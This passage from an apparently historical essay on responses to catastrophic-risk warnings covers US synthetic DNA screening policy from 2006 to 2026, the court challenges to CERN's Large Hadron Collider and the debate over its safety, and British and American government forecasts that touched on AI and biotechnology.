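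In December 2006, the NSABB advised the government to set common screening standards for synthetic DNA and make them mandatory, to tie federal research money to the use of suppliers that met them, and to repeal the smallpox law. A group of officials from several agencies began considering this advice in June 2007 and settled on voluntary guidance. They argued that guidance would be easier to update than a law as the science changed and would not require a new regulatory apparatus.

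This argument had some merit, because scientists disagreed about which sequences to treat as dangerous. But the government could have required suppliers to screen for dangerous sequences and left the list to a technical agency, as it already did with select agents.

### The report of 2007 and its critics

In October 2007, while the officials were still deliberating, a group from the J. Craig Venter Institute, MIT and a Washington think tank published a menu of possible policies. Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues (2007), in *Synthetic Genomics*, had spent 20 months on it with a core group of 18 experts. They made no recommendations, and grouped the options by the people they would affect:

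- Suppliers might have to screen orders with approved software, or check that each customer was a legitimate user.
- Owners of DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, might face oversight of the machines and the chemicals they use.
- Researchers and their universities might take on more responsibility for reviewing and vouching for the work.

BIO (2007), the American biotechnology trade association, applauded the report for policies that would support research as well as prevent misuse. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada that follows new technologies, called it "a disappointing effort" in *Syns of Omission* (2007) and said it ignored wider concerns about how quickly companies were putting the technology to use. Mongabay's *Civil society organizations respond to report on synthetic biology governance* (2007) pointed out that the Venter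 Institute was itself developing a synthetic organism.

The ETC Group had a fair complaint about the institute's interest in the outcome, but it wanted a different discussion, about farmers, patents and the power of large companies. In May 2006, it and more than thirty other organisations told synthetic biologists not to write their own rules. The biologists then met at Berkeley, where some proposed that suppliers screen orders and report suspicious ones, but the meeting ended without a vote. The campaigners wanted public control of the whole technology. Garfinkel and her colleagues wanted to keep dangerous DNA from a few malicious customers and to make laboratories safer, which was a much easier request for officials to handle.

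Even an easy request could take the government a long time to carry out. Gerald Epstein helped write the 2007 report and later co-wrote the history of screening policy. In June 2026, he and his co-authors on the history wrote that the government had still not put into effect mandatory screening software or the requirement that institutions verify their researchers as legitimate users.

### The guidance of 2010

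DNA suppliers drew up rules for screening orders before the government did. A group of German firms spent 2008 and 2009 on a code of conduct under which software would compare each order with a public database and a human expert would examine any worrying match. Expert review was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest suppliers offered a cheaper system that relied on a fixed list and dropped the expert. The journal Nature called the dispute a standards war. Critics said the cheaper system would be less effective than what many companies were already doing, and its sponsors withdrew it by September. The German code became final on 3 November. On 19 November, five other firms announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which had its own screening protocol.

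Eight days later, the department published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). BIO was "generally supportive" and regarded it as an important first step. HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), on 13 October. Under the guidance, suppliers should check both the customer and the sequence, and investigate further if either check raises a concern, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS guidance aims to prevent misuse of synthetic DNA* (2010). No other national government had published guidance of this kind, according to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

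Suppliers did not have to follow the document. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, states that the document creates no new regulations and that "Adherence is voluntary". Some passages only restated laws that already applied to companies, such as the controls on select agents and exports.

The careful firms followed the guidance, but most of them would probably have screened anyway, since they had written the protocols it resembled. The guidance could not make a firm screen if it preferred to save the money. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, described the same weakness in 2026 in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He complained that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

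### The forecast of an attack by 2013

The most alarming official statement of the decade came from a commission that Congress created in 2007 to study the spread of weapons of mass destruction. *Experts Respond to Commission on WMD Proliferation and Terrorism Report* (Tomero and Pearson, 2008) traces the commission's mandate to the law that followed the inquiry into the September 2001 attacks. Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, chaired the commission, and Jim Talent, a former Republican senator, was his deputy.

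*World at Risk*, published in December 2008 by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, opens with a forecast that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Bob Graham and Jim Talent, who led the commission, thought that terrorists would find a biological weapon easier to obtain and use than a nuclear one. They wanted tighter security in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, faster medical responses to an attack, and more international cooperation. The Arms Control Association reported that news organisations around the world immediately covered the forecast, and that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised it.

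The government adopted part of the advice. In July 2010, President Obama ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous select agents and protect them more strictly, and binding regulations followed in 2012. Senators introduced a bill to carry out more of the recommendations, but it never became law.

The forecast did not come true in any sense Graham and Talent would have meant. By the end of 2013, no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon. An attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013, the worst chemical attack of those years, killed hundreds of people, but most investigators blamed the Syrian government. In April 2013, a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to Obama and a senator, but nobody died. American prosecutors use the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" very broadly, and that same month they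 applied it to the home-made bombs at the Boston Marathon. The forecast was correct by that standard, but it would also have been correct in many ordinary years.

The commission's forecast was conditional, so its defenders could say that governments had acted in time, but the commission's own later work makes this hard to believe. In a report card to Obama on 26 January 2010, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast and gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. A forecast of slightly better than even odds can also be wrong once without being unreasonable. The main problem with the commission's forecast is that it rested on judgement, as Rees's even odds did, so an official could not tell from it how much to spend or what evidence should change it.

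### The synthetic genome and "prudent vigilance"

On 20 May 2010, the Venter Institute announced the first living cell controlled by a synthetic genome. Its scientists had copied the genome of a bacterium, about a million letters of DNA, with a few changes, and transferred it into a cell of a related species. Obama responded the same day, faster than the White House responded to any other event in this history. He wrote to Amy Gutmann, who chaired his new Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, and asked her to report within six months on the benefits and risks of synthetic biology and on what the government should do. A House committee held a hearing a week after the announcement.

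Gutmann's commission published 18 recommendations in December 2010. It thought the institute had not created life, because the genome was largely a copy and the cell that received it was natural. The central principle was "prudent vigilance", which meant that officials would assess a project's likely benefits and dangers before it began and continue to do so afterwards. Gutmann wanted a middle course between a strictly precautionary approach, which would hold a technology back until it was shown to be safe, and a permissive one, which would allow it until it was shown to be harmful. She asked the White House to coordinate the agencies and look for gaps in their rules within 18 months. Her commission saw no need at that stage for a moratorium or new regulations, and its advice was not binding.

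The ETC Group, Friends of the Earth and more than fifty other organisations objected on the day of publication. They argued that "prudent vigilance" meant no new regulation of a technology that the existing rules did not fit. They wanted a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until governments had proper rules and had studied the effects on health and the environment. In 2012, more than a hundred groups signed a longer set of principles with the same demand.

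The objection correctly described the immediate result. The principle required officials to keep watching but did not specify how serious a finding had to be to justify a rule. Still, the Venter Institute's cell was a poor reason for an emergency law. It was a slightly altered copy of a known microbe, in a laboratory already subject to federal safety rules. The dangerous use officials had in mind was synthesizing a known virus, which had been possible since 2002.

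The campaigners did better outside the United States. In October 2010, the members of the UN's biodiversity treaty, which the United States has never joined, urged governments to apply precaution when releasing synthetic life into the environment.

### Why officials could act on this warning

The anthrax letters had already killed people, so ministers and senators did not need persuading that a biologist might do harm. The letters also led to a large increase in biodefence funding, which gave agencies a reason to welcome advice on how to spend it. But the history of DNA screening suggests that the warnings mattered too. As far as the public knows, nobody had used synthetic DNA as a weapon, in 2001 or later. Suppliers and officials acted because Wimmer had shown what was possible, Church had proposed a remedy, and a journalist had embarrassed the industry.

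Existing agencies could also deal with engineered pathogens. The health department already enforced the select agent rules and funded much of the country's biological research, the Commerce Department controlled exports, and the FBI could take reports of suspicious customers. In 2010, no department had a comparable role for superintelligent computers.

The gene synthesis industry was small and wanted to help make the rules. Seven companies founded the 2006 consortium, and five founded the 2009 one. They feared that a single misused order would ruin all of them, and they had seen in the smallpox law what Congress might write without their help. Inspectors could also check their product against a list, which would not have been possible for molecular manufacturing.

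Human extinction hardly appears in any of this. Fink, Graham and Talent were concerned with terrorists, Annan added accidents, and Gutmann's commission weighed risks to health, security and the environment. None of the American measures required officials to believe the Oxford survey's 2 per cent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic. This made them easier to adopt, since a disease that might kill a few thousand people was reason enough to check orders.

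Under the 2010 guidance, DNA suppliers were to check orders for select agents, which officials had listed because they threaten public health or agriculture. Bostrom and Rees feared a pathogen worse than any in nature, and a list of known diseases is not a good way to find one. The checks might stop some attempts, because anyone making such a pathogen would probably still need to buy DNA. But nobody designed them for that purpose, and they did not apply to a government with its own laboratories.

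### DNA screening rules in 2026

The 2010 guidance stayed in force for thirteen years while the technology advanced. In October 2023 the department published a broader version, which was also voluntary. In April 2024 the White House tied federal research funding to screening. Under its framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that screened. The NSABB had recommended this link to funding in 2006.

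It did not last. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and they missed his deadline by 15 months. The replacement finally came out on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, it takes full effect in October 2027 and has these main features:

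- People and institutions that receive federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a short minimum length with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
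- New synthesis machines must refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for work offline.
- A violation can cost the offender its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's offence can count against a whole institution.

This is the first version with independent testing and serious penalties. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, who helped lead the 2007 study and is now at Stanford, told *Science* that the move from voluntary practice to verification was real progress. He doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also welcomed the policy but thought that the minimum length left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not deal with the many machines that laboratories already own, and that screening is only one of several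 defences. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

A company or private individual that receives no federal money can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Only Congress can close that gap nationwide, and it has two bills before it. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to require all suppliers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill dates from 31 August, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

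The bills have unusual supporters. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported on an open letter of 3 June from scientists, security experts and former White House officials who want mandatory screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* listed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The signatories worry that AI will give malicious people the knowledge they have so far lacked. AI systems already outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Suppliers such as Gammack's also want a law, because it would bind their less careful competitors too.

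Other countries have mostly gone no further than the United States. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, surveyed them shortly before the November policy:

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy of November 2026, with bills in Congress | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
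| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody |
| European Union | Proposed law of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every seller and manufacturer in the EU, if it passes |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if it passes |
| China | No national policy, though some large suppliers follow the industry consortium's standards | Nobody |

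The European proposal is the toughest, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could still have the widest reach, because American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers want to sell to them. The November policy uses only part of that buying power, and a later president can revise it. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. The organisation NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and try to pass the result early in the next Congress.

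## The particle collider: a warning taken to court

On 21 March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the European physics laboratory CERN from running the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which they thought might destroy the Earth. CERN, an organisation of 20 European states, had nearly finished building the collider in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel under the Swiss-French border and planned to start it that September. Anyone who feared the collider could therefore ask a judge to forbid a specific act on a specific date, which nobody could do about superintelligence or grey goo.

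### Black holes and strangelets

A collider sends two beams of particles around a ring in opposite directions at almost the speed of light, then collides them head-on. CERN designed the LHC to reach seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider, near Chicago.

According to Einstein's theory of gravity, even these collisions are far too weak to make a black hole. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity becomes strong at very short distances. Two colliding protons might then produce a microscopic black hole. Physicists expected it to evaporate at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s, but nobody had observed this radiation. Critics such as Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen, asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and a black hole survived inside the Earth and grew.

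The other main fear was of strangelets. Ordinary matter is made of electrons and two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would be a small lump that also contained a third kind, the strange quark. If strangelets could be stable and carry a negative charge, one might attract atomic nuclei and turn them into more strange matter. Rees had written that this could shrink the Earth to a dense, lifeless ball about a hundred metres across.

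Wagner had started the public argument about strangelets by accident. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law review article, traces it to a letter he wrote to *Scientific American* in 1999 about the danger of black holes from a new collider at the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel prize, replied that black holes were not credible there but that strangelets were "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". He added that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but the press took up the idea anyway. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three colleagues for a safety review. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* gave theoretical reasons to exclude the danger and pointed out that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions.

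### CERN's answer

CERN had commissioned a safety report on the LHC in 2003 and asked for a new one before the start. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based their main argument on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth. Rees himself had helped to introduce this argument in 1983, to show that accelerators would not destabilise empty space and destroy the universe. For the LHC it goes as follows:

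1. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary proton needs an energy of about 100 million billion electronvolts to match an LHC collision. The most energetic rays carry a thousand times as much.
2. About 250,000 rays with at least the necessary energy hit the Earth every second. That makes more than 30,000 billion billion since the planet formed.
3. CERN expected about 100 million billion proton collisions in each of its two largest detectors over the life of the experiments.
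4. Nature has therefore already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has a much larger surface.

This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two equal beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth might therefore have survived every cosmic ray and still be at risk from the collider.

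Ellis and his colleagues acknowledged the difference and addressed it by drawing on a longer study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. They argued that if particles can create a black hole, it should also be able to decay back into particles, even if Hawking's theory is wrong. If it did not decay, it would probably have an electric charge, because the quarks that formed it do. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made. Billions would have collected there by now, with no visible effect.

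The remaining case is a black hole that is both stable and neutral. A black hole would lose its charge through a process very similar to Hawking radiation, so one that could not evaporate would probably stay charged. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless worked out what a stable, neutral one would do. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, it would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. If there are only five or six, it might grow fast enough to endanger the Earth.

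For that case they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of dead stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. Such stars would stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume them much more quickly than it could consume the Earth. Cosmic rays would have made plenty of these black holes, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs and neutron stars much older than they could be if black holes consumed them this way.

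The reply on strangelets relied on temperature. A strangelet would break up at tens of billions of degrees, and the particles from Brookhaven's collisions matched a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and his colleagues compared making a strangelet there to producing an ice cube in a furnace. They expected the LHC to be at least as hot, to have a lower density of the particles that strangelets need, and so to be even less likely to make one.

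Four of the report's five authors worked for CERN. Bostrom had objected in 2002 to safety reviews by people with a stake in the result. Francesco Calogero, a physicist and former secretary general of the Pugwash conferences, had complained in 2000 that many colleagues who discussed the Brookhaven risk cared more about public relations than about objectivity. CERN's staff had reason to worry about bad publicity. According to Johnson, Mangano said at the Oxford conference in July 2008 that most member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

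The physicists published their reasoning and numbers, so a sceptic could check the rate of cosmic rays or the ages of the stars, whereas the AAAI panel gave the public no comparable reasons for its doubts about an intelligence explosion. KET, a committee of German particle physicists, replied directly to Rössler in *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008). The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, discussed the fears in *LHC Projekt*, a paper for members.

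### The American case

American courts dismissed Sancho and Wagner's case without deciding whether the collider was safe. The case failed for lack of jurisdiction, the legal power to hear it, and for lack of standing, which in a federal court requires a credible injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy.

They wanted an injunction against CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the machine. Their case depended on a law that requires an environmental review before any "major Federal action". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor found that the United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the stated construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She ruled on 26 September that this role was too minor to count as a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. She had received the safety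 report and a brief from Wilczek and two other physicists, but she did not rule on the science. She wrote that Congress had not passed the law to bring this debate into a federal court. The collider was already out of action by then. An electrical fault had damaged it a week earlier, and repairs took more than a year.

Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*, three judges upheld the dismissal in August 2010, this time because he lacked standing. They held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They considered only what Wagner had alleged and did not examine the scientific evidence. They added that he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so CERN was not a party and a ruling in his favour would not have stopped the collider.

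### The European complaints

In August 2008, Rössler and other opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the start of the collider, arguing that the experiment violated the right to life. The court refused but had yet to rule on the right-to-life claim, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. The judges gave no reasons, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, by a critic of the project, so their refusal does not show what they thought of the physics.

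A German woman living in Zurich made a more modest request. She wanted the German government to press CERN to keep the collisions at energies that older machines had already used. She took the government to court because CERN itself has immunity from the courts of its member states. She thought that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. In 2008, courts in Cologne and Münster refused to issue an urgent order. They held that the danger was not likely enough to justify one and that the government had assessed it properly.

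Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to hear her complaint on 18 February 2010 because she had not substantiated it, but the judges explained what a successful warning would need. The greater the possible harm, they said, the lower the probability at which the state has to act, and current science must practically rule out an apocalyptic disaster. If experts cannot completely rule out a coherent account of how one might happen, the government must take precautions or, where it is itself involved, stop.

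But the person giving the warning has to provide that account. The woman had relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or worked out in detail, and she wanted the state to disprove them. The judges objected that people could then block any research project by inventing a warning. She had failed to give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, in the English wording of *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

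The constitutional judges also refused to settle the scientific dispute. They checked only whether the lower courts had been entitled to accept the government's assessment. An appeal court in Münster later came closer to ruling on the physics. It relied on CERN's two safety reports to conclude that science ruled out a danger, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

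### Posner's calculation for Brookhaven

In his 2004 book on catastrophe, Posner, himself a judge, multiplied the chance that the Brookhaven collider would cause a disaster by the cost of that disaster, and concluded that the machine was probably not worth the risk. None of these judges made that calculation.

His figure for the loss from human extinction, $600 trillion, shows how much such a conclusion depends on the probability of disaster. In 1999, three physicists at CERN had put the chance of a dangerous strangelet at less than 2 in a billion for each year that Brookhaven ran. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected loss of at most $1.2 million a year. If, for illustration, the research was worth $100 million a year more than it cost, the yearly chance of disaster would have to reach 1 in 6 million, about 80 times the physicists' upper limit, to cancel out that benefit.

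Anyone who uses Posner's $600 trillion to reject the collider must therefore distrust the physicists' limit or think the research was worth very little. Nobody knows how to put a price on knowledge about quarks. A Cambridge physicist later found mistakes in the risk figures of both the CERN paper and Brookhaven's own review, which gave some reason to distrust the limit.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

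Physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano spoke of less than 1 in 10^40 in his Oxford talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Two days later, three researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute told the Global Catastrophic Risks conference why they would not take such a number at face value.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the paper based on that talk, gave a formula for the point that Bostrom later used against very small estimates, that the analysis behind them may be wrong. The full risk has two parts:

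risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that CERN's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the second part of the sum is 1 in 10 million. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is 650 expected deaths. Mangano's figure belongs in the first part and is so small that even an error of a factor of a billion billion would make no difference to the total.

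Ord and colleagues also did the calculation in reverse. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the collider, and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to study the question further.

They considered 1 in 10,000 generous to CERN. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when lives were at stake. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

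The Brookhaven review also had a flaw. In 2005, five years after that collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

CERN's best reply was already in the work of Giddings and Mangano, which combined several arguments. For a disaster to happen, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly inside the Earth, yet leave white dwarfs and neutron stars intact. A mistake in one argument would not invalidate the others. Ord and his colleagues agreed that this made the case for safety much stronger, but did not think it settled the matter.

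Ord and his colleagues also answered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They replied that a falling pencil has no plausible way of doing so, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. This reply supports CERN's case more than they acknowledged. If the evidence from stars excludes the known ways in which a collider could destroy the Earth, running it starts to look like dropping the pencil. A hidden mistake in the safety report would remove one reason for confidence, but it would not make dangerous black holes exist. The limit of 0.15 per cent may therefore be much easier to meet than they suggested.

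Physicists have used the LHC for research since 2010 and have looked for microscopic black holes without finding any. The woman in Zurich had feared that the planet might be destroyed within five years, a period that ended long ago. Nearly all physicists had judged the warning wrong before the collider started. The German constitutional court noted that even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their theories.

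No other institution in this history answered a warning about its own work in as much detail as CERN. It had a strong incentive to do so, because it depended on governments for money and public fear could have threatened that funding. It also had a kind of evidence that nobody could have produced about superintelligent AI or molecular manufacturing, since cosmic rays had been causing much the same collisions for billions of years.

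## Government forecasting offices and risk registers

Unlike the judges who considered the Large Hadron Collider, government forecasting offices could study a risk without waiting for a lawsuit. Between 2006 and 2008, officials in Britain and the United States published several documents that touched on AI, biotechnology and human enhancement. Forecasters at the British Ministry of Defence went furthest, writing a paragraph about technologies that might end humanity.

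### The British papers of 2006

Britain's Horizon Scanning Centre worked under the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, who wanted to know what issues might arise over the next 50 years and what might surprise the country. It commissioned 270 papers on subjects including energy, population and stem cells, according to The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* (2006). Slice of SciFi (2006) reported that the centre's contributors thought artificial retinas and drugs to lengthen life dramatically were about a decade away. Surgeons have since implanted artificial retinas, but life-extending drugs of that kind do not yet exist.

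Reporters were most interested in "Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?", a paper by the consultancy Outsights and the polling company Ipsos MORI. According to InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans*, the paper predicted calls for robots to have human rights if artificial intelligence came into wide use, or if robots "can reproduce and improve themselves". Robots might then vote, pay taxes and do military service, and the state might owe them housing and medical care. "Robo-rights" predicted largely beneficial effects but also possible problems with energy and waste, according to techpartner.news' *UK research calls for robot rights*.

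Good's intelligence explosion also begins with a machine that can improve itself. But the passages that reporters quoted from the British paper discuss what the state would owe such a machine, and the closest they come to conflict is a robot suing for its rights.

The roboticist Alan Winfield (2007), in *The Rights of Robot*, noted that the paper was only a little over 700 words long. It gave the prospect one star out of three for likelihood and a date at least 21 years away. Slice of SciFi reported that the paper did not address the likelihood of such a robot, so the star may have referred to the rights rather than the machine. Winfield thought the chance of robots having rights within 50 years was negligible, because the robots of 2007 were about as intelligent as insects, and he compared the paper to a script for the cartoon *Futurama*.

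In January 2008, the think tank BioCentre held *Robots & Rights*, a symposium on the paper, in London, where Bostrom spoke about the ethics of artificial minds. As an example of the wider exercise's usefulness, The Register reported that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, had cited the findings in its bid for government funding.

### The Ministry of Defence's doomsday paragraph

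The Ministry of Defence looked far ahead because a weapon system can take more than 15 years to design and buy, and may then stay in service for another 20 or 30. Its think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, produced regular forecasts covering 30 years. The January 2007 edition, *Strategic Trends* (2007), contains more than 500 possible developments, whose probability the forecasters graded in words with fixed meanings. "Will" meant a probability above 95 per cent, "likely" above 60, "may" or "possibly" above 10, and "unlikely" below 10.

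The forecasters considered it "possible" that people would replicate "genuine intelligence" before 2035. If they used "possible" as they had defined it, they gave this a chance of more than one in ten. Two years later, most of the AAAI panel dismissed fears of an intelligence explosion. The forecasters also thought that AI combined with robotics was likely to let machines kill without human intervention. Noel Sharkey and his colleagues founded their committee against such weapons later, in 2009.

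On biology, they expected longer lives, drugs that improve memory, and implants that raise human performance above normal. They also warned of "designer bio-weapons" and of attacks that use genetic information to target particular ethnic groups.

The most extreme possibilities are in a separate section on "strategic shocks", events that the forecasters considered very unlikely or extremely infrequent. One shock, "New Humans", is close to what the Center for Genetics and Society feared. In this scenario, doctors develop genetic treatments, and other people use them to enhance strength and the senses. The differences between individuals or societies then become a new reason for conflict.

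Another, called "Doomsday Scenario", mentioned fears that nanotechnology might damage the environment, that genetic modification might get out of control, and that AI might be superior to human intelligence "but without the restraining effect of human social conditioning". The worst outcome it described was "the end of the world, or at least of humanity". A British defence document thus covered both loss of control and extinction in 2007, in terms that Joy or Yudkowsky would have recognised.

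The ministry had instructed the centre to assess the probability, frequency and magnitude of the shocks it identified, but the doomsday entry has no probability, date or advice. The chapters on ordinary trends each include a section on what they mean for defence, but the chapter on shocks does not. Rear Admiral Chris Parry, who ran the centre, admitted in his foreword that some of the shocks might seem to verge on the fantastic, and asked readers to consider which ones would have seemed likely 30 years earlier. According to a note at the front, none of the findings were the official position of the ministry or the government.

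### The American intelligence reports of 2008

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the American intelligence agencies, published two reports in 2008 looking ahead to 2025. For *Disruptive Civil Technologies*, published in April, it had a consulting firm choose six technologies that might noticeably strengthen or weaken the United States: treatments for ageing, materials for storing energy, biofuels, clean coal, service robots, and the "internet of things" (everyday objects connected to a network).

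The consultants expected robots to care for the elderly and take over unskilled jobs, and thought terrorists might use unmanned vehicles. They worried that longer lives would strain pensions and health budgets. These were sensible concerns for a 17-year forecast, but the firm was looking for changes in American power, and its list did not include superintelligent AI.

*Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008, covered world politics as a whole. It listed technologies that enhance human strength and thinking among those that might see a breakthrough by 2025. It described the possibility that terrorists would use biological agents to cause mass casualties as one of the greatest concerns. It also included a scenario in which a natural pandemic infected a third of the world's people with illness and killed hundreds of millions.

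That pandemic would be a global catastrophe by any definition used at Oxford that summer. The council's analysts were willing to publish an enormous death toll, so the scale of a threat alone does not explain why they left out superintelligence. They could describe the pandemic using past influenza outbreaks, but nobody had yet seen a machine redesign itself.

### The workshop of 21 July 2008

The day after the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks ended, Crispin Tickell chaired a smaller meeting in the city to bring the conference's speakers together with policymakers. Participants were to discuss what governments, particularly the British one, could do immediately. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists 28 people, of whom two were serving British officials.

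Dan Hamza-Goodacre worked on climate change adaptation at Defra, the environment department. When asked how well he could argue for spending on events 50 years away, he said that early action would avoid near-term losses, expensive alterations to new buildings and roads, and irreversible losses. As an example of the choices involved, he said that if classrooms are going to overheat, a government can put up with it, close schools in the hottest weeks, design schools with better ventilation or install air conditioning.

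His answer shows that British officials could plan for the distant future when they had a forecast and ordinary decisions that depended on it. An architect designing a school in 2008 could allow for hotter summers, but neither Defra nor any other department had an equivalent decision to make about superintelligence.

The other official, John Tesh, was deputy director of capabilities at the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit with about 50 staff in London. The government had created it in 2001 after floods, fuel protests and a foot-and-mouth epidemic among farm animals. Tesh described the National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office was about to publish for the first time. It would compare emergencies that might happen in Britain over the next five years.

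A participant objected that some of the greatest risks would not appear within fifteen years, and that waiting would leave society much less able to cope. Tesh replied that his unit was free to consider longer periods, but that five years was enough to anticipate most common risks in time. That was true of floods and epidemics, but the participant was asking about uncommon risks.

The participants made six recommendations. They wanted more research on the most severe catastrophes that might happen in 10 to 50 years, planning for several disasters at once, and better forecasting methods, such as prediction markets and teams that look for flaws in a forecast. They also wanted Britain to do more to keep highly enriched uranium from terrorists, steadier conditions for companies to invest in climate adaptation, and an international process to assess biotechnologies that could make weapons easier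 to design.

They recommended nothing on AI or molecular manufacturing, although Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix were listed as participants. The record does not attribute discussion remarks, so it is unclear whether the three raised either subject. Tickell's speakers had concentrated on nuclear terrorism, social collapse and climate, subjects on which a British minister might have acted that year.

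### How a risk got onto the register

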